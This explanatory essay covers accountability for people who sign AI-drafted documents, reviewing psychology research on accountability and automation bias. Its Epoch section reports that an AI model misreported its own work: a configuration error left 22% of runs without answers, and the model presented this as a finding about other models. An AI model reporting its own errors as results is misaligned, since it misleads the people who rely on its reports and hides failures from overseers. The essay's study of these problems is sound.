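# Making signatories answerable for AI-drafted documents: accountability, pre-commitment and the scrutiny they produce

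## Signing documents drafted by AI: the problem and the basic terms

Governments, companies and law firms rely on documents that one person prepares and another approves. The signatory is the person who approves a document by signing it and may later have to answer for it. AI systems now write many of the drafts, quickly and fluently, but a person still approves them. Psychologists have studied how people think when they expect to justify a decision for about four decades, and a separate line of research covers how people respond to advice from machines. Both are relevant to what gets a signatory to check a draft before signing it.

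Suppose that at one o'clock a senior official in a housing department receives a 60-page policy on inspecting rented homes, which has to go out at five. An AI system wrote it from a two-page brief and a folder of department files. It contains cost estimates, references to statutes, a summary of a public consultation and a recommendation. At 400 words a page, it is 24,000 words long and takes an hour and forty minutes to read once at an ordinary 240 words a minute. If each page has two statements that could be checked against a source, she then has 70 seconds for each of the 120, with no time for phone calls. She will have to choose which to check, or she could read the summary, skim the rest for tone and sign at half past one.

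Scrutiny is the effort put into checking a document's statements against evidence and reasons. Time with the file open is a poor measure of it, since the official could spend all four hours correcting punctuation.

### What a signature records

The signature looks the same however she spends the afternoon, and it is usually just as valid. In general, a signature takes effect because the right person made it, on the right document, meaning to approve it. Fraud or a missing procedural step can invalidate it, but inattention usually doesn't. This is sensible, because a landlord who receives the policy can see who signed it and when, but not how carefully anyone read it, and he could hardly rely on any official document if its force depended on that. Rules differ between legal systems, and some signatures come with a statement that the signatory has made inquiries, though making that statement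 also requires only a signature.

Long before AI, officials signed papers they had not checked. This was often reasonable, because someone on the team had looked up the statute, someone in finance had built the costing, and either could come and explain. By signing, the official vouched for their work. When an AI system drafts a paper from a brief, it is possible that nobody has looked anything up, and the signature page does not show whether anyone did.

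In a real case from Kingsland, Georgia, the city manager drafted a data centre ordinance with ChatGPT, according to Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026). The council passed it unanimously (Wilkins, 2026, *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT*) and later rescinded it. The ordinance named a zoning district that the city reportedly does not have (Downing, 2026, *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*).

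### Responsibility, liability, a name and an expectation

People who want signatories to take more care tend to say that someone should be "accountable", but the word can mean at least four things.

The official is responsible for the policy because approving it is her job, even if nobody ever finds the mistake in it. She is legally liable if a court or regulator can punish her or make her pay. That depends on the jurisdiction, the kind of document and usually some standard of fault, and for a public policy the department is often more likely to be held liable than she is. Her name on the cover is separate from both responsibility and liability. It lets a reader trace the policy to her, but it doesn't show that she read it, since a minister's name can appear at the foot of thousands of letters that the minister has never seen.

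The signatory may also think it likely, as she reads, that someone will ask her why page 31 puts the cost at £4 million. An analyst whose name is on nothing expects such questions if she has to brief a hostile committee tomorrow, while a fully liable official may not if she believes that nobody will ever open the file.

The expectation matters most for the afternoon itself. Liability and her name on the cover can change what the official does between one and five only if she has them in mind then. Responsibility is a partial exception, because some people check documents out of a sense of duty, without thinking of an audience.

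Psychologists mostly use "accountability" to mean an expectation. Their most quoted definition, by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, is an explicit or implicit expectation that other people may ask one to justify what one believes, feels or does. A broader definition, by Hall and Ferris, doesn't require justification, only that people expect an audience that matters to them to evaluate what they do and believe that reward or sanction may follow. *Hour of Judgment*, Sluga's doctoral thesis on accountability experiments, compares the two and distinguishes them by account-giving, which means describing and explaining what one did.

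Suppose the minister will look at the inspection figures in two years and decide on the official's promotion without asking for her reasons. The official is accountable in the broad sense but not in the narrow one. Researchers use "accountability" both for experiments that require participants to explain themselves and for those that only attach rewards to outcomes, and this difference can affect results. The definition that best fits a signatory draws on both senses. It is the expectation that one may have to justify one's beliefs or actions to someone else, with consequences attached. The consequences need not be formal, because, as Sluga points out, people are highly alert to how an evaluation may affect their reputation.

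Felt accountability is how answerable a person believes she is, and it can differ a good deal from what the written rules imply. An official whose every approval is open to audit, but who has signed forty policies without a call from an auditor, may hardly feel answerable. Survey researchers measure the feeling with an eight-item questionnaire that includes statements such as "I often have to explain why I do certain things at work". Sluga considers such scales blunt, which seems fair, but the idea behind them is sound, because a formal system works through what the people inside it believe about it.

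### Automation bias

Even an official who expects questions and intends to check a finished AI draft can still be subject to automation bias, which is the use of a machine's output in place of one's own checking. It produces two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, an official doesn't notice that the draft leaves out a statute that limits inspections. In a commission error, a person follows machine advice that other evidence contradicts. For example, an official signs a draft that gives the cost as £4 million when the finance department's note gives £14 million.

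Skitka measured both errors clearly in *Automation*, a report to NASA's Ames Research Center on experiments from the 1990s. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol and a moving target together while watching a map and a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever their craft passed a waypoint or a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 such events. Half the students had only these instruments, and the other half also had an automated aid that displayed a message at each event and recommended a response. The experimenters told the second group that the aid could miss events or give faulty advice, but that the gauges and map were always right.

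The aid displayed nothing during six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid recommended a response that the instruments contradicted during six other events, and students followed this wrong advice an average of 3.92 times. Nearly a quarter of them followed it all six times, and one student never did.

Exaggerated faith in the aid does not explain this very well, because the students relied on it even though they underestimated its reliability. The aid was 94% reliable, both in announcing events and in the advice it gave, but their average guesses were between 81% and 82%. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds, although this correlation does not show which came first.

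Students still did better with the aid, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it. Skitka's averages imply that the aid added about eleven correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and lost about six on the twelve where it failed. If those rates held at other levels of accuracy, which is very uncertain, the aid would stop improving overall performance once about one output in five was wrong. Removing the aid is therefore not an obvious remedy, even though people using it miss a class of mistakes that people working unaided nearly always catch.

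Skitka also tested some remedies that an organisation might try first, on 144 students who worked alone or in pairs. Some students were told they must verify every directive, some saw the word "Verify" beside each one, and some had a partner who shared the monitoring. None of the three measurably reduced either kind of error. Students who had the two errors explained to them beforehand followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directives, against 3.84 for students with ordinary training, but their omission errors did not change. With 48 crews on each side of the main comparisons, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Still, the results give little reason to expect that an order to check, or a second name on the form, will be enough on its own. Neither experiment varied whether the students expected to justify their performance.

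Reading a policy differs from flying a simulator because an official can return to a page at any time, whereas the simulator's gauge left the red zone after ten seconds. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes medical studies that are closer to the official's task. In one, 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated system. In the simpler cases, incorrect computer advice increased commission errors by 65.8% compared with no advice. In another, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first without AI help and then with it. In 38 of 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%, they gave up a correct first answer for a wrong one from the AI.

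These two studies show different failures, which Jovchevski and colleagues call weak and strong automation bias. Weak automation bias is following the machine without looking at the contrary evidence, which they treat as akin to negligence when the stakes are high. Strong automation bias is looking at that evidence and deferring to the machine anyway, which they treat as a failure to exercise the judgement that the role demands. The official shows the weak form if she never opens the finance note, and the strong form if she opens it, sees £14 million, and decides that the AI system must have had a better source. A rule that gets her to open the note prevents only the weak form.

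They also count a mistake as bias only if a person with the expertise for the role could have recognised the contrary evidence with proper effort. Mistakes caused by an unreasonable workload do not count. By that standard, some of what the official misses at 70 seconds a statement would be the fault of whoever gave her only an afternoon to review them.

### Whether the drafts still need checking

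Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring to a machine can be rational when it reliably and significantly outperforms people at something they cannot verify. If all AI drafts met that standard, a signatory who read them closely would be wasting time.

The research organisation Epoch AI tested something close to this in October 2026, when it gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work. The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders applied the standards that Epoch sets for its employees. The two leading models met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judged in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the work on every task would have been sent back for revision or rejected outright if a person had submitted it. A new round with newer models followed on 17 November. Hong (2026)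 reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their limit on output length too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what those models can do. This failure would worry a signatory more than the averages do, because finding the error required going back to the runs, and a reader who checked only whether the write-up made sense could easily have passed it.

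The scores don't measure errors per page, and they come from a research group's tasks rather than government policy work. The models are improving fast. Hong and colleagues dropped one chart-making task from the test because a model now does it acceptably on most first tries, and Epoch has partly automated that step. Better drafts will not necessarily make the signatory's work easier, because an official who has found nothing wrong in the last twenty drafts has less reason to look hard at the next one, and the remaining errors may be the ones that sound plausible.

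The 60 pages on the official's desk are therefore likely to be mostly sound and wrong somewhere. The natural proposal is to make her answerable for them, but in experiments on accountability, the effect has depended on the form it takes. If she expects questions, she might check the finance note. She might instead look for a way to defend the £4 million, or stay at her desk until five with the file open and check nothing. Which kinds of answerability lead signatories to check a document, and which lead them only to prepare a defence or appear to check?

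## How the audience and the timing of the demand shape thinking

By the mid-1980s, experiments on accountability seemed to contradict each other. Negotiators who had to justify a deal to their own side found it harder to reach a compromise. People who had to justify their impression of someone paid more attention to evidence that didn't fit it. Business students who had to defend a failing policy in a simulation committed more resources to it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock proposed that all of these people were looking for an easy way to keep the respect of whoever they answered to. They differed in whether they knew what their audience thought and whether they had already taken a position.

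### The social contingency model

Tetlock set out this theory, the social contingency model, in a 1985 chapter that Psych Safety's *Accountability* summarises. Its two main motives are the desire for approval from the people one answers to and the desire to think no harder than necessary. Sluga lists three other motives in the model, including a wish to assert one's autonomy, but they matter much less.

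Suppose the housing official knows that the minister wants more inspections, and that only he will ask her about the policy. The easiest way to keep his approval is to recommend more inspections, which she can do without opening the finance note. Tetlock called this shortcut the acceptability heuristic. It leads to conformity, which means shifting one's stated position towards what one expects the audience to approve.

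Now suppose she expects questions from an audience whose views she doesn't know and can't easily guess. She has no position to copy. The questioner might think the scheme too expensive for landlords or too weak to protect tenants, so her safest preparation is to work out what either critic would object to before she settles on a view. In Tetlock's account, she makes the effort of this preemptive self-criticism only because the easier option isn't available.

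If she approved the policy last week and learns today that a committee wants to see her, she will put most of her effort into finding reasons why she was right, which is called defensive bolstering. Switching to the committee's view would make her look weak, and finding faults in the policy would give her more to explain. An official who spends three evenings assembling arguments for the £4 million looks as diligent as one who spends them finding out whether it should be £14 million.

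Sluga divides such an episode into stages. A loan officer assesses an application, approves the loan, and then keeps receiving information about the borrower. If the officer is asked for reasons only after approving the loan, the reasons can still improve but the decision can't. On this model, an audit of signed policies makes officials read more carefully only if they expect it while they are reading.

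### The 1989 experiment

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested all three responses together. They asked 325 participants about four controversial policies: affirmative action quotas, tuition charges at the University of California, a freeze on nuclear weapons, and capital punishment.

Some participants were not accountable to anyone. The experimenter told them that their answers were confidential, that they should mark each page with a five-digit code they chose themselves, and that researchers at another institution would analyse the results. The rest expected to explain and justify their opinions to another participant in a tape-recorded conversation. Some of them knew nothing about this person's views, while others had been told that the person was consistently liberal or consistently conservative.

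The order of the tasks also varied. Some participants had five minutes to write their thoughts on each policy and then rated it on seven-point scales, such as unfair to fair. Others rated it first and wrote their thoughts afterwards. In both orders, participants knew before giving any ratings whether they would have to justify them.

Two scorers then graded the written thoughts from 1 to 7 for integrative complexity, which measures how many perspectives a person takes into account and how far they connect them. One participant, who scored 1, called capital punishment barbaric, cited the commandment against killing, and couldn't see why anyone found the question hard. Another, who felt torn between disgust at some crimes and fear of executing an innocent person, scored 3 for recognising two considerations without relating them. A third, who scored 5, explained why victims and criminals see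 the matter differently, and then supported execution only for especially vicious crimes with no doubt about guilt. Nobody scored 7. The score doesn't depend on whether a person supports or opposes the death penalty.

The table shows the averages. The ratings also run from 1 to 7, and higher ones are more liberal.

| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts before ratings | Complexity, thoughts after ratings | Average rating, thoughts first | Average rating, ratings first |
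|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

Participants wrote their most complex thoughts when they faced an audience whose politics they did not know and had not yet rated anything. On all four issues, their thoughts were more complex than those of people who were accountable to nobody, though the difference on tuition was not statistically reliable. Most of the difference disappeared when participants knew their audience's politics.

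Once people had given their ratings, an unknown audience had the opposite effect, and the average complexity of their thoughts fell from 1.64 to 1.39. Tetlock and colleagues had expected people to simplify their thinking after taking a position even if nobody was going to ask about it, but participants who answered to nobody wrote equally complex thoughts in either order. Thinking narrowed only when people had both a stated position and someone to defend it to. This is a concern for anyone who plans to improve approvals by adding a questioner, because the same audience was associated with better thinking before people gave their ratings and worse thinking afterwards.

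### Conformity takes thought

People also shifted their ratings towards the views of partners whose politics they knew. The average rating was 4.80 among those who answered to nobody, 5.49 among those who answered to a liberal partner and 4.37 among those who answered to a conservative one. The audience made a reliable difference only when participants had written down their thoughts before rating the policies, rather than rating them straight away.

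I think this is a problem for the original model. If conformity were a quick way to avoid thinking, people should have conformed at least as much when they had no time to think. Tetlock and colleagues concluded that participants had tried to see the issues as their future partner would and had adopted some of that view. The shift shrank, but didn't vanish, when the researchers statistically controlled for the thoughts participants had listed. An official who knows what the minister wants may therefore conform even when she has time to think, because she may use that time to find reasons to agree with him.

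Some of these shifts don't last. Tetlock told Beck in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* that some people shift their views towards an audience's and revert once the audience has gone, while others drift towards the prevailing view without noticing.

People facing an unknown audience mostly don't seem to have played safe by choosing the middle of the scale, which would have taken no thought. Their ratings averaged 4.68, above the midpoint of 4 and close to the 4.80 average among people who were accountable to nobody.

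People with a known audience did better on another measure in the same experiment, which was how one-sided their thoughts were. The researchers calculated this as the share of each person's thoughts that fell on whichever political side had more of them. Among people who wrote their thoughts first, the share averaged 0.82 for those who answered to nobody and for those with a liberal partner, 0.75 for those with an unknown partner, and 0.74 for those with a conservative one. Most participants leaned liberal, so a conservative partner was usually an opponent. People who expect an opponent seem to think of more counterarguments even when they know what the opponent believes, although they also shift their stated position slightly toward the opponent's.

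### What half a point is worth

An unknown audience raised scores by 0.49 on a seven-point scale. Even the highest-scoring group averaged only about 2, between the scores of the participant who found capital punishment simply barbaric and the one who was torn. Typical participants in that group were still some way from weighing trade-offs in any developed way.

Complexity is also different from accuracy. A nuclear freeze has no correct rating, and participants had no documents to check, so they wrote from what they already knew and felt. An official could write a thoughtful note on landlords' costs and tenants' safety and still miss the error in the cost estimate. The experiment shows that an unknown audience can make people consider more sides of a question, but not that it would make them open the finance note, as scrutiny of the draft requires.

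The researchers also asked the participants who expected a conversation to sign their names, to strengthen their sense of personal accountability. Participants who didn't have to answer to anyone used only their codes. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of signing from the effect of expecting to be questioned.

Participants signed after completing the rating scales. Those who wrote their thoughts first had therefore finished writing before they signed, so signing can't explain their score of 2.05. Those who rated first had probably signed by the time they began to write. If the signature had any effect of its own, it more likely added to the bolstering than to the self-criticism. This is speculative, since nobody varied the signature separately, but it gives some reason to doubt that a signature at the end of a process improves the thinking that came before it.

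The stakes were also low, since the worst that participants faced was an awkward conversation with a stranger. On seven-point scales, accountable participants reported more nervousness than the others (4.30 against 3.11) but also more fun (3.93 against 3.15). An official who could lose a promotion might find accountability less enjoyable.

### When people learn that they must answer

Two other experiments come closer to the official's task, because participants had evidence to work through. In 1983 Tetlock asked people to judge a murder case. Those who didn't expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to the evidence they saw early on. *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989) reports that expecting to justify it eliminated this effect and improved people's memory of the evidence. But people had to know before they saw the evidence, and those who found out afterwards were as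 attached to their first impressions as people who answered to nobody.

The early evidence in a policy draft is usually the summary on page one, and it would be useful to know that expecting questions reduces its influence. However, the evidence people read first doesn't always influence them most. When 407 law students read a murder case for *Law and order effects*, the evidence they saw last had the most influence. Some documents may not produce the bias that Tetlock removed, in which case accountability would have nothing to correct.

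*Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task* (Tetlock and Kim, 1987) provides the stronger evidence because its task had right answers. Participants read how real people had answered 16 items of a personality test and predicted how the same people had answered 16 more. Some knew before reading that they would have to justify their responses, some learned this after reading, and some never had to. Those who knew beforehand formed more complex impressions, made more accurate predictions, and had confidence closer to their actual accuracy than either of the other groups.

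The people who learned late had read the material but had not yet made a prediction, so they were still free to decide. This suggests that a signatory needs to know before she opens the draft that she will face questions about it, and that a warning printed above the signature line comes too late. Unlike participants in the laboratory task, a signatory who learns late can go back and reread the document, but on a busy afternoon she may not.

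Tetlock and Boettger report that the more complex thinking accounted for the gains in accuracy in this task, which makes complexity a more credible measure than it first appears. In their own experiment, though, the same kind of thinking did harm. They asked 160 students to make predictions, such as the grades of a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some participants also read details that had no bearing on grades, such as how often he played tennis. People tend to make less extreme predictions when a useful fact comes with useless ones, and the participants who expected to justify themselves did this more than the others. They also responded more strongly to relevant extra facts, so accountability made them use more of the information they had without making them better at judging which of it was relevant.

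With 70 seconds for each statement, the official's main problem is deciding which ones matter. A 60-page draft may contain dozens of fluent, harmless details, and a conscientious official who attends to all of them may have little attention left for the cost estimate.

Officials have experience that students lack, and one experiment with professionals partly supports the idea that experience helps. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff at several advertising agencies judged 12 advertisements privately, received research data, and then predicted how much consumers would like each one. When the research was of little use, people who expected to justify their predictions relied more on their own judgement, so they could to some extent tell useful data from useless data. But they also leaned towards the habits of their own departments. Accountability led research and account staff to give the data more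 weight and creative staff to give it less. It also raised people's confidence whether or not their predictions were accurate, the reverse of what Tetlock and Kim found with their personality test.

Nobody had described an audience to these professionals, but they had one in mind because they knew what sort of reasoning their own bosses respected. Government lawyers and economists probably know this about their bosses too, and each could check a draft in the way their profession admires while neglecting the part that is wrong.

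### Defending a policy that is failing

In the 1989 experiment, participants bolstered opinions they had formed minutes earlier. In 1979 Fox and Staw studied a situation with more at stake, in which business students played administrators deciding how much more to invest in a policy that was going badly. The experimenters varied the administrator's job security and the board of directors' resistance to the policy. Participants committed the most when their jobs were insecure and the board was sceptical.

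In this simulation, the most stubborn defence of a mistake came when signatories' jobs were threatened and they faced a hostile committee, conditions an organisation might impose to make them careful. This is likely because admitting an error is riskier when one's job depends on having been right.

I don't put much weight on the size of this effect. It comes from a role-play with students, and Sluga notes that researchers recently failed to replicate a related finding that accountability increases people's commitment to a failing course of action. The role-play also differs from the official's situation on the afternoon she receives the draft, because her policy has not yet gone wrong. The finding becomes relevant a year later, when the first complaints about the costs arrive and she is the person best placed to say that the estimate was mistaken.

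### The conditions in the 1999 review

In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. They concluded that people are most likely to think self-critically when they learn, before forming any opinion, that they will answer to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also care about accuracy, be reasonably well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and be more interested in how people reached a judgement than in the judgement itself.

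The questioner's expertise matters because people prepare for the questions they expect. An official who will be questioned by someone who can read a costing has reason to check it. If the questioner knows nothing about housing finance, the official needs only a plausible story, which an AI draft already supplies. Accountability may also make it harder for people to notice the flaws in such a story. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, cite research in which accountability made people more susceptible to plausible but wrong reasoning.

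People who see an audience as illegitimate, with no business influencing their beliefs, may assert their views more vigorously or disengage from the task, according to a passage of the review that Beck quotes. Tetlock added in the interview that people need to respect the audience. If officials regard the department's auditors as box-tickers looking for someone to blame, more audits could make the officials more defensive or less engaged.

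All of these conditions are hard to meet at once, and Tetlock, the researcher most associated with the benefits of accountability, doesn't think that organisations usually meet them. He told Beck that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms of accountability" make people more self-critical, and that most forms do not improve judgement. He also warned against simple extrapolation from the laboratory, because people outside it answer to several audiences at once and try to influence them in return.

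An audience whose views are unknown seems to me the hardest condition to meet in a government department. The official has worked for the minister for two years, and even if she had never met him, the brief given to the AI system probably reveals what he wants, and the system will have built the draft around it. Tetlock's 1985 chapter singled out one arrangement that addresses this, the political scientist Alexander George's "multiple advocacy", in which advocates from different parts of an organisation hold a structured debate. George considered it crucial that the leaders keep their own views to themselves. A minister could do this for some decisions, but hardly for a policy he promised at an election.

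When the main audience's views are known, adding a second audience with different preferences may help. Sluga gives the example of performance reviews. Managers who must face the people they rate tend to rate them too generously, so some companies make managers answer to a committee that compares ratings across teams. The 1989 experiment gives this idea a little support, since the liberals who expected a conservative partner had balanced thoughts. The official might answer both to the minister, who wants the scheme, and to a finance committee that would rather not pay for it. She might, however, just look for wording that both could tolerate.

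### Does a finished draft leave the signatory uncommitted?

The model makes nearly opposite predictions for people who have taken a position and people who haven't. An official who opens a finished policy at one o'clock doesn't clearly belong to either group.

Before she signs, the signatory is in some ways uncommitted, because she has told nobody that she agrees with the draft and nobody can quote it against her. The participants who bolstered in 1989, by contrast, had just given ratings that they knew their partner would see. An AI draft may leave her freer than a colleague's would, because she can throw away ten minutes of a machine's work without the awkwardness of sending back something a colleague worked on for three weeks.

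On the other hand, she may have written the brief herself, in which case the draft recommends roughly what she asked for. She also has nothing else to send at five. The deadline itself may also affect her thinking. Kruglanski and Freund (1983), in *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, tested the hypothesis that time pressure makes people less aware of alternatives to a judgement, while fear of getting it wrong makes them more aware. The official is under both pressures, so they may work against each other.

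People can read evidence with bias even before they commit themselves to a view. Scientific American's *Tentative Verdicts Distort Jurors' Final Decisions* reports that Carlson and Russo gave mock trial materials to 126 students for a civil case and 122 for a criminal one. All of them watched a court video that warned against hasty conclusions, but their tentative leanings still affected how they saw new evidence. Newswise reports that 85% of prospective jurors in a courthouse distorted the evidence, by about twice as much as the students did, and that the distortion grew with their confidence in whichever verdict was ahead. The researchers suspected that the prospective jurors arrived with stronger beliefs. A senior official who has worked on housing for twenty years probably also brings stronger beliefs to a document on the subject.

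A draft that opens with its recommendation could easily create such a leaning by page two. But a leaning is weaker than a commitment, and accountability may affect the two differently. If the official is only leaning, expecting questions could still make her look at the evidence against the recommendation, but if reading the draft works like taking a position, it could make her defend the recommendation instead. I suspect she starts out closer to the leaning juror and becomes more committed with every paragraph she edits. None of these experiments tested people who had to approve a finished document, so I hold this view tentatively.

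Researchers could test the effect of timing with a fairly simple experiment. They would give officials the same AI draft, with errors planted in it to see which ones the officials catch. Half of the errors would make the recommendation look better, for example by understating its cost, and half would make it look worse. One group would learn before opening the draft that people whose views they don't know will question them about it. A second group would learn this after reading the draft but before signing it, and a third would expect no questions.

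If officials start out uncommitted, those who learn early that they will be questioned should find more overstated and understated costs than those who expect no questions. If they start out half committed, they should correct the overstated costs, which make the recommendation look worse than it is, but leave the understated ones alone. In the worst case, they would find fewer understated costs than officials who expect no questions. Another group could receive the department's files without the draft or its recommendation and judge how strongly each piece of evidence supports the scheme. If officials who had read the draft rated the same evidence as more favourable, the difference would show how much of their leaning came from the draft.

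## Judging the reasoning or judging the result

An official who knows before opening a draft that she will have to answer for it may be judged on how she reached her decision, which is called process accountability, or on how the decision turned out, which is called outcome accountability. Suppose the draft estimate for an inspection scheme is £4 million. A committee might ask how she satisfied herself that the figure was right, or the department might wait two years and judge her by what the scheme actually cost.

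Most experiments comparing process accountability, which judges the reasoning, with outcome accountability, which judges the result, have favoured process accountability. But a ten-month forecasting experiment favoured outcome accountability, and attempts to repeat some of the earlier findings have shown weaker effects or none. Judging her by results also looks more direct, since the department cares about her reasoning mainly because it wants policies that work.

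### How experiments create the difference

To create process accountability, researchers tell participants in advance that they will have to describe or justify their method, in writing or in an interview. Sluga points out that researchers create outcome accountability in two ways. Some ask participants to account for the result. In one negotiation experiment, participants had to write a report on whether the deal they reached was acceptable for their company. Other researchers ask for no explanation and tell participants only that results will count. Comparing this second version with process accountability changes both what participants are judged on and whether they have to explain themselves.

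In an influential early comparison, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) asked people to estimate probabilities about other people's attitudes. Those who expected to explain their method gave more accurate and better calibrated probabilities than those who were accountable for their results. Good calibration means, for instance, that things a person calls 70% likely turn out to be true about 70% of the time.

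Sluga has two doubts about this experiment. The outcome group competed for prizes that went only to the five most accurate people, which may have encouraged gambling. Someone who thinks an answer is 70% likely has some reason to say 100% if a good score wins nothing. The researchers also excluded comparatively many people from the outcome group for failing a check on the instructions, which could have biased the comparison.

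De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, had participants play a marketing manager predicting the popularity of mobile phones designed for elderly people. The phones differed in colour, size, shape and keyboard layout, and participants learned from experience by seeing each phone's actual popularity after their prediction. Some expected to see one of the phones again and justify how they could tell its popularity, and any bonus depended only on the quality of their argument. For the others, any bonus depended only on the accuracy of their predictions.

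In the simple version of the task, each feature added a fixed amount to a phone's popularity, and the people who had to justify their method predicted better. In the complex version, the features interacted. For example, red might make large phones more popular and small ones less popular. The two groups were about equally accurate in this version. De Langhe and colleagues concluded that process accountability improves people's analysis of what each feature contributes, but that this analysis doesn't help much when the contributions depend on each other.

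A policy contains both kinds of problem. Checking whether a costing adds up is like the simple task. Predicting how landlords, tenants and inspectors will react to each other is more like the complex one, and there the official may benefit less from having to explain her method.

### A ten-month forecasting tournament

These experiments lasted a single session and gave people little time to learn from their mistakes. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) followed 1,850 forecasters from August 2014 to June 2015. They could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June, and update their answers until each question closed. All first took a 90-minute course on good forecasting practice, such as looking up how often similar events had happened.

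The researchers then randomly assigned people to one of three kinds of accountability. The outcome group received scores for accuracy alone. The process group received a monthly score out of 100 for how they worked. Half of that score measured activities that had been associated with accuracy in earlier seasons, including how often people updated their forecasts and how many links they put in their explanations. The other half came from trained forecasters outside the experiment, who rated how useful the explanations were and how well they applied the course. The hybrid group received both scores, weighted equally.

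The table shows how accurate each group's averaged forecasts were, and how often the outside forecasters changed their forecasts after reading an explanation. The accuracy measure is the Brier score, which runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst possible. Someone who gives 75% to an event that happens scores 0.125.

| Accountability | Brier score (lower is better) | Readings that changed the reader's forecast |
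|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |
| Hybrid | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |

The outcome group was the most accurate by a small margin. On a question with two possible answers, a forecaster would score 0.277 by giving 63% to the right one and 0.330 by giving it 59%. The difference between individual forecasters was less clear, as it was small on the Brier score and there was no reliable difference overall on a second measure of accuracy. On both measures, though, the two groups were about equally accurate on early questions and the outcome group was ahead on later ones, a pattern that would not have been visible in a single-session experiment.

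People who reported using the course's guidelines more often were more accurate in all three groups, so following good practice was not the problem. Chang and colleagues suggest that people can learn lessons from results that the guidelines leave out, and that people who answer for their method have less reason to look for those lessons. The process score may also have measured the wrong things. Good forecasters may update often because they have noticed something new, and rewarding people for updating doesn't make them notice more.

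The process group's explanations changed readers' minds most often. Across all groups, 85% of such changes made the reader's forecast more accurate. The average improvement was about the same whichever group the explanation came from, so the process group passed on more useful information overall. This matters when an official has to brief colleagues who will carry out the policy. But the process group also made the least accurate forecasts, so a committee should be careful about inferring from a good explanation that the official got the figures right.

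The hybrid group came close to the best group on both measures. People showed little sign of struggling to meet both standards at once, which Chang and colleagues had worried about.

Forecasters with no accountability did much worse than those held accountable for outcomes, at 0.41 against 0.28. This comparison is weaker because the unaccountable group was not well matched to the other, had no training and received no feedback. A separate test suggested that the training made little difference, but the missing feedback could explain some of the gap.

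### Why explaining a method might help

The best-supported explanation is that people who expect to explain their method think more analytically. In a questionnaire given by De Langhe and colleagues, participants who had to justify their method reported more deliberate thinking, which partly explained their better predictions. In another experiment, on investment decisions, eye-tracking showed that people searched the available information more thoroughly under process accountability. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, however, found no difference in how much information people looked at.

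Sluga used the same questionnaire in four experiments. In two, people reported more deliberate thinking under process accountability, but the difference was smaller than de Langhe and colleagues had found. The third showed no meaningful difference. In the fourth, people reported less deliberate thinking under process accountability, and the difference was about as large as the original one.

Siegel-Jacobs and Yates proposed that outcome accountability may impair thinking by causing stress, because people can't fully control results and may worry about failing. Sluga knew of only one earlier study that had measured stress, and stress levels were similar under process and outcome accountability. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates also proposed that process accountability gives people guidance, while outcome accountability is like shouting "get a hit" at a batter. Sluga finds this implausible, because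 participants in most experiments are told only that they must explain their method, not what a good method would be.

Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, suspect that people who had to explain their reasoning were given friendlier instructions. An interview about how someone made a decision can suggest that the researchers value that person's views, while people who answered for results often heard only about a bonus. Even saying "we ask that you explain" instead of "you will be required to explain" may matter. Sluga finds this idea plausible but thinks it still needs testing. In an office, asking about reasoning could also have the opposite effect, because a manager who wants to see every step of someone's work may seem not to trust them.

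Patil and colleagues also point out a difference that matters more for organisations. In most experiments, people under process accountability didn't know what their evaluator considered a good method, while people under outcome accountability often knew the standard, such as the prediction of a statistical model. Process accountability therefore usually came with an audience whose views were unknown, which, according to the social contingency model, makes people criticise their own reasoning. Some of its apparent advantage may come from this uncertainty rather than from the focus on method.

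Government departments often prescribe a method in manuals and checklists. If that method is poor, process accountability can make things worse. Sluga reports that in a 2016 test by Patil, Tetlock and Mellers, people did better under outcome accountability when the prescribed method was wrong for the task.

This could easily happen with AI drafts. Suppose the department's checklist was written when people wrote the drafts, and the official has to confirm that finance has seen the costing and that every statute has a reference. She can tick both boxes even if the draft's cost contradicts the finance note and one of the statutes doesn't say what the draft claims. If she has to answer only for following the checklist, she has done nothing wrong.

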